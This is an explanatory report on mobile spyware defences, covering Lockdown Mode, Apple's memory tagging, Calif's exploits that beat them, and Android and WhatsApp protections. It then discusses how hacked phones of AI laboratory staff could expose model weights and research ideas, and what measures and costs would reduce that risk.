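Lockdown Mode is meant to keep spyware out, but it doesn't remove an implant that is already there. Dark Reading's *Apple 'Lockdown Mode' Attack Subverts Key iPhone Security Feature* describes an experiment by the security company Jamf in December 2023. Jamf's researchers compromised an iPhone and then changed the code that turns the mode on. When the owner pressed the button, the phone restarted only part of its software and displayed the usual signs of Lockdown Mode without any of its protection.

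Jamf knew of no attacker who had done this. Apple had made the trick harder in iOS 17 by moving parts of Lockdown Mode into the kernel, where changes normally require a full restart. The experiment still matters for someone who turns the mode on after receiving a threat notification, because an infected phone could show that the mode is on when it isn't.

### How memory tags work

Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), introduced with the iPhone 17 in 2025, is designed to stop attacks that make a program use the wrong part of its memory, as both FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS did. It doesn't require the owner to give up any features.

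With memory tagging, the phone gives a block of memory a small secret number, called a tag. The address a program uses to reach that block carries the same tag. Whenever the program reads or writes there, the processor checks that the two tags match.

Suppose a program stores a picture in block A, which has tag 5. The next block, B, contains a password and has tag 9. An attacker who controls the picture's address tries to use it in three ways:

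| Attempt | Tag on the address | Tag on the memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the picture in block A | 5 | 5 | The processor allows it |
| Read past the end of block A, into block B | 5 | 9 | The processor blocks it, and the phone closes the program |
| Read block A after the phone has reused it and changed its tag to 12 | 5 | 12 | The processor blocks it, and the phone closes the program |

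Arm's underlying design allows 16 tags, so an attacker guessing at random has a 1 in 16 chance of being right and a 1 in 256 chance of being right twice in a row. Each wrong guess closes the program and leaves a record that an investigator might find.

An attacker who can discover the tags doesn't need to guess them. Processors save time by starting work on instructions before it is clear whether they are needed, and small differences in timing can reveal secrets. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* cites research showing that attackers could learn tags on Google's Pixel phones this way. Apple says it designed its own chips so that the tags have no effect on this early work.

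Tags also can't catch every memory error. If the picture and the password were in the same block, they would share a tag, and the processor would let the program read from one into the other. Apple acknowledges this gap but says that such flaws are extremely rare and that even fewer are useful for a complete attack.

### Apple's tests of memory tagging

Apple's own team of attackers worked on MIE from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype phones. They took exploit chains that real attackers had used against iPhones and tried to make them work on the new system. Apple published results for six chains. MIE stopped each one at one or more steps, and the team could not repair any of them by substituting other flaws.

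The team also tried newer flaws that it chose because they seemed most likely to survive. Some still affected memory, but Apple found the effects too unreliable to build an attack on.

These results are good evidence that MIE breaks the methods attackers used before it existed. But Apple tested its own product and chose the chains, and the attackers who built them had no reason to prepare for memory tags. A fairer test would be for someone outside Apple to try to build a new chain for a protected phone.

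Many phones lack MIE because Apple provides it only on devices with an A19 or M5 chip or later. Even a fully updated iPhone 16 doesn't have it. On newer phones, MIE covers the kernel and more than 70 of Apple's own programs. Other companies have to turn it on for their apps, so a messaging app's protection depends partly on its developer.

### Calif's attacks on protected devices

The security company Calif provided that outside test in 2026, starting with a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. One of its researchers found the flaws on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Calif calls it the first public exploit to corrupt the kernel's memory on a Mac with MIE.

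The exploit changed only data, without adding code, and gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. It required the attacker to be running a program on the Mac already, so it could serve as the last part of an exploit chain but not as the initial break-in. Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, helped find the flaws and develop the exploit. Calif wrote that getting past MIE still took human expertise.

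In October, Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro at a conference in Paris. According to iTnews, it defeated MIE and was still in place after the phone restarted. A week later the company jailbroke Apple's new iPhone Duo through Signal and iMessage on the day it went on sale. Calif has not published the technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether the owner would have had to open anything.

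On 3 November, Calif posted a video of a jailbroken iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. The attack used a malicious PDF sent through AirDrop, Apple's system for sharing files with nearby devices. It was not a zero-click attack, because the owner had to accept the file. Accepting it got the file past one of the barriers that a stranger's message would have faced.

BGR calls the video the first confirmation that Lockdown Mode "can be fooled". That is fair if it means someone can take over a phone while the mode is on. The video doesn't contradict Apple's statement in March, because Calif was demonstrating an attack on a test phone, not spying on anyone. It also doesn't show that the PDF could get through Lockdown Mode without the owner's help.

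Calif's results make it much harder to believe that either defence makes a phone impossible to hack. About 13 months after the first phones with MIE went on sale, the company demonstrated an iPhone jailbreak that beat it. NSO was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on new ways into phones, so a spyware company could probably afford similar work. Nobody has shown that a spyware company has succeeded, and Calif's demonstrations don't show how reliable its exploits would be against thousands of different phones.

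### Android's Advanced Protection Mode

Android's closest equivalent to Lockdown Mode is Advanced Protection Mode, which Google introduced with Android 16 in 2025. One switch turns on several defences, including ones that block apps from outside approved stores, turn off 2G and restart a phone that has stayed locked for three days. The mode can also turn on memory tagging for apps on phones that support it.

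Apple argues that tagging is less effective on Android because Google has not built it as deeply into the operating system. Apple is a competitor, but the research on Pixel phones supports part of its criticism. When Google Project Zero attacked a Pixel 9, two of the phone's protections did not work as documented, which is another reason to test such defences.

Advanced Protection Mode also includes intrusion logging, which is meant to preserve evidence that Android's normal logs can lose. It stores an encrypted copy of security records off the phone, which the owner can later give to an investigator. Such a record might have helped with Francesco Cancellato's phone, on which Citizen Lab found no trace of Graphite.

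Logging doesn't block attacks, but it could discourage them if spyware customers expect investigators to recover more evidence. It can't record events that the phone doesn't detect, so an empty log would not prove that a phone was free of spyware.

### WhatsApp's strict settings

Lockdown Mode changes Apple's own apps much more than other companies' apps, so WhatsApp introduced its own strict account settings in 2026. These block attachments from people outside the owner's contacts, silence calls from unknown numbers and turn off link previews.

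These settings should reduce how much code a stranger can reach, for the same reason Lockdown Mode does. They would be less useful if an attacker first took over the account of someone the target knows, because the malicious file would then come from a contact. The phone's owner also has to trust WhatsApp to reject a blocked file before any vulnerable code opens it.

### Updates and restarts

For most people, installing updates quickly is the easiest useful defence, because it limits attackers to their newest exploits. The spyware customers who infected the phones of the Serbian student and Stelios Kouloglou appear to have used older ones.

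Owners of older phones sometimes have no security fix to install. On 28 September 2026 Apple fixed the CoreGraphics flaw that may have been used in targeted attacks, but iTnews reports that the fix for the iPhone XS, XS Max and XR came four weeks later, although Apple's warning also applied to those phones. During those weeks, attackers knew which part of the software contained the flaw, and even careful owners could not fix it.

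The fix for a flaw in shared code can also reach users of different products at different times. In 2023, the developers of the WebP image format published a fix for the BLASTPASS flaw on 7 September, the day Apple planned to release its own. Beer records that Google's fix for Chrome followed on 12 September. Anyone could study the published fix in the five days before Chrome users received it.

Updating a phone doesn't necessarily remove an attacker who already has access. In Calif's November video, the phone stayed jailbroken after iOS 27.2 was installed, according to Cybernews' *Apple’s Lockdown Mode faces fresh scrutiny after iPhone jailbreak video*. Appleosophy's *Can Lockdown Mode still protect your iPhone?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the same attack would work on a phone already running iOS 27.2. The update may therefore block the attack without undoing an existing jailbreak.

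Restarting a phone can remove spyware that exists only in its working memory, although the Pegasus implant captured in 2016 could survive a restart. Even when a restart works, an attacker with a zero-click exploit can infect the phone again. Citizen Lab found that Pegasus had infected the phone of María Luisa Aguilar Rodríguez of Centro PRODH in June 2022 and twice more that September.

A restart is still worthwhile because it takes a minute and may force the attacker to repeat the attack. Repeating it is easy if the exploit works, but each attempt may cause a crash that leaves evidence on the phone. Someone who has received a threat notification should speak to an investigator before restarting, since a restart can destroy traces in memory.

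### Attacks that avoid these defences

Memory tags can't stop an attack that relies on a logic flaw, which is a mistake in the rules a program follows. In such an attack, every program uses its own memory correctly. FORCEDENTRY's escape from its sandbox was one example.

Other attacks don't involve the phone's software, such as using a stolen password to read someone's email from another computer. Apple recommends two-factor authentication and passkeys, which replace a password with a cryptographic key. Both make logins harder to steal but may not stop someone who has already copied a session cookie.

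Messaging apps create a similar risk when they let people link a computer to their account, because the computer receives its own copy of the messages. An attacker who tricks the owner into linking the attacker's device can read new messages without an exploit, and end-to-end encryption won't help because the app treats that device as the owner's. Spyware on a computer the owner linked deliberately can give an attacker the same access, and Lockdown Mode on the phone doesn't protect a linked Windows laptop.

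Physical access can also make a zero-click exploit unnecessary, as with NoviSpy in Serbia. In Lockdown Mode, an iPhone has to be unlocked before it can connect to a computer. This helps if someone steals a locked phone, but much less if police take the phone and force the owner to unlock it.

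## What the record implies for AI laboratory staff

People who work at AI laboratories are exposed to the same exploits as journalists and officials, but a state that attacks their phones may want the weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes and belong on the laboratory's servers. The attacker would have to use what is on the phone to reach those servers, or to reach someone who has access to them.

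### From a phone to the servers

Security expertise doesn't prevent the initial compromise. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that the attackers behind Operation Triangulation used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of Kaspersky's own employees.

An attacker who infects a researcher's personal phone may learn from its messages and contacts who manages the servers, who is unhappy at work and when a new model will finish training. The attacker can also use location data to find out where the researcher meets colleagues. If the researcher reads work email on the phone, the attacker can copy the session token that keeps the account logged in and may be able to open the account from another computer. Brad Arkin, a former chief trust officer at Salesforce, warned in Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026) that a login with an employee's stolen credentials would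 look like normal activity.

Attackers have already broken into a company through an employee's own device. An employee of LastPass, which makes a password manager, had an old version of a media program on a home computer. That version had a flaw that the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. RAND reports that the attackers used the flaw to record the employee's keystrokes, then used the captured password to open sensitive company material.

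One password shouldn't be enough at a well-defended laboratory. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. It then set a security level (SL) for each class. Some of the measures would directly hinder an attacker who starts from a phone:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures relevant to a hacked phone |
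|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers; hardware keys for sensitive systems |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Approval by several people; software that makes the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; no phones near the weights |
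| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network; protection for key staff |

A hardware key is a small device that an employee plugs into a computer or holds against it. It stores a secret that never leaves the device and uses that secret to answer a new challenge at each login. An attacker who controls the phone can read login codes sent by text message but can't copy the key. However, a stolen session token may work without the key, so the key gives little protection if the phone holds a session that can reach the servers.

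The procedure for replacing a lost security key can undo the protection the key provides. RAND warns that alternative ways of logging in are often neglected and less secure. If an employee can replace a lost key with a code sent by text message, an attacker who controls the employee's phone doesn't need the key. "Break glass" accounts, which give some technical and legal staff emergency access to sensitive information, carry a similar risk because they bypass many other defences.

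Requiring several people to approve an action makes one stolen account less useful. If an attacker had a 20% chance of taking over each of two approvers' accounts, the chance of taking over both would be 4%, provided the attempts were independent. They might not be, because an exploit chain that works on one approver's phone probably works on the other's too.

Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy one terabyte. At ten kilobytes per second, it would take more than three years. RAND found that experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt it.

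The experts also disagreed about how much security would stop the most capable states. Some thought SL3 was enough, while others thought no system could significantly hinder them. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

### What the laboratories claim

In 2024 the laboratories often specified in their safety policies which attackers they meant to resist, but RAND found no concrete plans in those policies for the necessary security measures.

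OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said more recently that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. "Nation-states" could refer to the attackers in SL4 or SL5, so it's unclear from her statement whether OpenAI claims to resist a leading power's most determined effort.

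Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told The Indian Express that some employees had warned for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information with relative ease. One of the five said that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. Such a large move suggests that OpenAI considered its existing defences inadequate.

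### What an attacker can gain without the weights

A phone may be more useful for stealing ideas than for stealing weights. A model's architecture, its basic design, is small enough for an engineer to remember. A follow-up RAND report on algorithmic insights, the know-how behind better models, identifies 44 ways to steal them. It finds that insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread more widely. An implant on a phone can copy the chats and record the meetings in which researchers discuss these ideas.

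US prosecutors have accused an OpenAI engineer of trying to record such a meeting. On 13 October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Spyware on a phone in that room could have recorded conversations there without anyone planting a device.

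Private messages and photographs can also help an attacker recruit or blackmail someone. RAND describes how a spy might ask an employee for a small favour, such as copying a file, then threaten to report them for doing it. The spy can also pretend to share the employee's beliefs, and would know what those were from reading their messages. An employee who thinks AI should advance more slowly, for example, might believe they were helping a campaigner.

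Mint reports that OpenAI trains its staff to recognise approaches by spies. In one training scenario, which Mint doesn't describe as a real case, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground, asks about work, and turns out to be a spy. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

Blackmailing one employee may not be enough to get a model's weights. If several people have to approve access, the attacker must deceive or coerce the others too. Requiring approval doesn't protect ideas in this way, because anyone who knows an idea can repeat it.

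### iVerify's disputed iPhone crashes

The closest thing to direct evidence of a zero-click attack on people at AI companies is a set of unusual iPhone crashes. In June 2025 the security company iVerify (2025) reported suspicious activity on the phones of people connected with governments, political campaigns, media organisations and AI companies in the United States and the European Union. It believed one attacker had targeted six phones. Four had crashes that iVerify linked to a particular flaw, and two had what it called clear signs of successful exploitation.

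The flaw was in imagent, the program that handles iMessage traffic. When people change the name or photo they share with their contacts, iMessage can send those contacts a "nickname update". iVerify's *What's in a (Nick)name* explains that several updates in quick succession could make one part of imagent change a list while another part was still reading it. The program might then use memory it had already released. That normally causes a crash, but a skilled attacker might be able to control the contents of that memory. Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 18.3.

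iVerify examined crash data from nearly 50,000 devices and argued that the crashes were too rare to be ordinary. Its figures conflict. The technical report puts them at less than 0.001% of all crash logs, but a table in the same report gives 0.0016%, and the online summary gives 0.0001%. All of these are tiny shares, but an ordinary bug can also be rare if it depends on unusual timing.

The owners' jobs are better evidence, because iVerify saw the crashes only on phones belonging to people whom advanced attackers were likely to target. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of iVerify's users were likely targets. If 10% were, the chance that four random crashes would all affect such people would be 0.01%. If half were, it would be about 6%. iVerify wrote that most of its users were ordinary consumers and employees, but it did not publish the share who were likely targets. It also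 counted people in government, media and technology as likely targets, which could cover many of its customers.

On one phone, several folders for message attachments changed about 20 seconds after a crash, and investigators later found them empty. iVerify had seen spyware remove its traces this way but acknowledged that the owner might have deleted many messages at once. A senior EU official, whose phone had also crashed, received a threat notification from Apple about a month later. The notification is good evidence that someone targeted the official, but it doesn't show that the attack was connected to the crash.

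iVerify wrote that a phone could process nickname updates from unknown senders, but in its own tests an update got through only if the two phones had already been in contact. For the proposed attack to work, an attacker who knew only a phone number would have had to find a way around that restriction.

Apple acknowledged the bug but rejected the claim of an attack. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, told Axios that Apple's data from iPhones pointed to a "conventional software bug" and that iVerify had not provided meaningful technical evidence (*Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S*, 2025). Apple probably has crash data from far more phones than iVerify does, but it did not publish the data behind its conclusion. Both companies have a commercial interest, since iVerify sells phone security and Apple sells the phones.

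The technical report is more cautious than iVerify's summary. It expresses "moderate confidence" that someone attempted an attack and that at least one attempt succeeded. Even that conclusion is hard for outsiders to accept without a captured exploit or implant, or a known spyware server.

iVerify thought circumstantial evidence might point to China. AP (2025) reports that the victims worked in fields of interest to the Chinese government, and that Chinese hackers had targeted them before. China denies allegations of cyberespionage. People in those fields would also interest other governments, so their jobs are poor evidence of who was responsible.

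The case is even weaker as evidence about AI laboratories. Axios mentions only one AI company and doesn't name it. It also doesn't say whether the phone linked to that company showed signs of a successful attack.

### Later attacks with old exploits

More recent reports describe confirmed infections using publicly known exploits. Researchers disclosed the DarkSword iPhone exploit chain in March 2026, and within a week a newer version appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Help Net Security reports that criminals then adapted it. In one case, the attack on an iPhone began when an Instagram advert loaded while the owner was scrolling. This is evidence, though from a security vendor, that an advert has infected a phone, which the investigation of Discover-Tech did not establish.

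iVerify estimated that spyware had infected 1.07 of every 1,000 consumer iPhones and iPads it monitored. People who install a security app may be more worried about attacks than most, or more careful, so the rate may not apply to AI laboratory staff. Criminals seeking passwords or cryptocurrency accounted for three-quarters of the detections.

DarkSword can still endanger an employer, because it can take passwords from the Keychain, where the iPhone stores them. Every DarkSword or Coruna infection that iVerify found among its business customers affected someone at or below the level of managing director. A laboratory that protected only its top executives might therefore miss most infections. iVerify also knew of no Apple threat notification sent to any phone on which it had confirmed these exploits, so staff can't rely on Apple to warn them.

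State hackers also use old exploits. On 4 November 2026 Sekoia described a campaign that it attributed, with moderate-to-high confidence, to Russia's APT29. *Hackers Target iPhones and Android Phones* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the attackers put malicious code on legitimate websites, including some belonging to organisations in the United States and Europe. The code could infect outdated phones as soon as the page loaded, then steal passwords and session cookies. Phones with current updates were safe from these attacks.

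Neither report identifies an AI laboratory among the victims. The adverts reached the networks of chip companies such as Nvidia, but nobody has confirmed an infection there.

### Whether fear of losing a chain would deter a state

A state with a secret exploit chain has to weigh the value of each target against the risk of exposure. Suppose a chain would cost $5 million to replace and each target has a 2% chance of exposing it. The expected loss from attacking one person is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000. With 50 targets, the chance that at least one exposes the chain is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, so the expected loss is $3.2 million.

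The weights could be worth far more than that. RAND cites estimates that GPT-4 cost OpenAI $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. Both models are old, and a current one may be worth more. The laboratories' market values would be a poor guide to what the weights are worth. Mint reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each expected to seek a valuation of more than $1 trillion when they go public, but a thief wouldn't get their customers, staff or future models.

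A phone can be worth attacking even if it is unlikely to lead to the weights. If the weights are worth $200 million to the attacker and hacking one phone costs $0.1 million, the hack is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting them by more than 0.05 percentage points. Hacking 50 phones would have to raise it by more than 1.6 points.

Better detection increases the expected loss, but only up to the price of the chain:

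| Chance that each target exposes the chain | Expected loss with 1 target | Expected loss with 50 targets | Average number of targets before exposure, including the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.005 million | $0.24 million | 1,000 |
| 2% | $0.1 million | $3.2 million | 50 |
| 10% | $0.5 million | $5.0 million | 10 |
| 50% | $2.5 million | $5.0 million | 2 |

Even if every attack exposed the exploit chain, the state would lose only $5 million. The attack would still be worthwhile if it raised the state's chance of getting the model weights by more than 2.5 percentage points. Better detection helps mainly by reducing the number of people the attacker can reach. If each attack has a 2% chance of exposing the chain, the chain lasts for 50 targets on average, but at 10% it lasts for only ten. If few employees have useful access, the chain could be exposed before the attacker reaches any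 of them. The first discovery would also prompt the laboratory to check everyone else's phone.

The calculation changes if the state needs the same chain elsewhere. Suppose exposure would also end its spying on several foreign ministers, which it values at $95 million, bringing the total loss to $100 million. Attacking one employee would have an expected cost of $2 million, and to be worthwhile it would have to raise the chance of getting the weights by at least one percentage point. Attacking 50 would have an expected cost of $64 million and would have to raise the chance by at least 32 points. The state would have good reason to spare most of the staff, but much less reason to spare the person most likely to be useful.

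Some attackers don't seem worried about exposure. Rocky Cole of iVerify said that DarkSword's users "don't care if it gets burned", according to iTnews' *Researchers uncover 'Darksword' iPhone spyware*. He was describing mass attacks by careless hackers, so an agency with a better exploit chain may behave differently. But the agency's risk of exposure may be well below 2% per target, because investigators so rarely expose its attacks. Losing a chain matters even less if the agency has a spare. If an employee's phone is out of date, the agency can use an already public exploit and risk almost nothing.

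Fear of losing an exploit chain would therefore probably limit how many laboratory employees a state attacks, but it would not protect the most useful ones. A state may also have easier ways to get a laboratory's secrets. In January 2026 a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets and giving them to China. He already had access to the company's information, so the theft did not require hacking a phone.

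### Measures for staff and their costs

The most useful measure is to keep work accounts off personal phones, so that an attacker who infects one finds no work sessions to copy. This requires the laboratory to buy second phones and staff to carry them. A work phone can be infected too, but the employer can enforce updates and inspect it without reading the employee's private messages. The separation fails if colleagues discuss work in a private group chat because it is quicker, so the approved app has to be convenient enough for people to use.

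An infected phone can record conversations even after work accounts are removed from it. Staff should leave phones outside meetings about sensitive research and away from the machines that hold the weights. This makes staff harder to reach in an emergency, including by their families, so the laboratory needs a landline or someone outside who can pass on messages.

Hardware keys are cheap compared with the systems they protect, so each person should have a spare. Replacing a lost key should require an identity check in person, not by text message. Work sessions should expire quickly so that a stolen token soon stops working. Staff will have to log in more often, and someone travelling without a key may occasionally lose a day of work.

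Lockdown Mode has a good record against known spyware, and its main drawback is the loss of some everyday features. iVerify could not determine whether Lockdown Mode affected the nickname flaw, although Cole told Axios it would probably have helped. Staff who can approve access to weights should use it on both their phones. Everyone else should at least install updates promptly, which would have blocked the attacks Sekoia described.

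Regular forensic checks could reveal infections that cause no warning, but a restart or software update can remove DarkSword and erase the evidence, according to Help Net Security. Staff could save the phone's diagnostic records immediately before each update, then install the update without waiting for the records to be analyzed.

Checks also produce false alarms. Suppose a laboratory has 3,000 employees and their phones are infected at the rate iVerify found among consumers, which would mean about three infected phones. A check that caught 80% of infections and wrongly flagged 1% of clean phones would find two or three of them and raise about 30 false alarms. An expert would have to investigate every alarm, and some employees with clean phones would worry for days.

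Families need help too, because an attacker can use a partner's phone to listen at home or a child's phone to track the family. RAND warns that attackers may also threaten a target's friends and relatives. A laboratory could offer relatives the same checks and advice, and pay for new phones when theirs stop receiving updates. Relatives must be free to decline, because the laboratory has no authority over them.

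These checks could give an employer far too much access to its employees' lives. A copy of a phone may contain medical records, private photographs and messages from people who never agreed to an inspection. If the laboratory kept such copies, blackmailers would also have a strong reason to steal them. An outside examiner should therefore do the checks with the owner's consent, tell the employer only whether the phone is infected and which work accounts are at risk, and then delete the copy. The employer should also promise not to discipline anyone for private matters the examiner sees. Otherwise, the employees who are easiest to blackmail because they have the most to hide would also have the most reason to refuse the checks.
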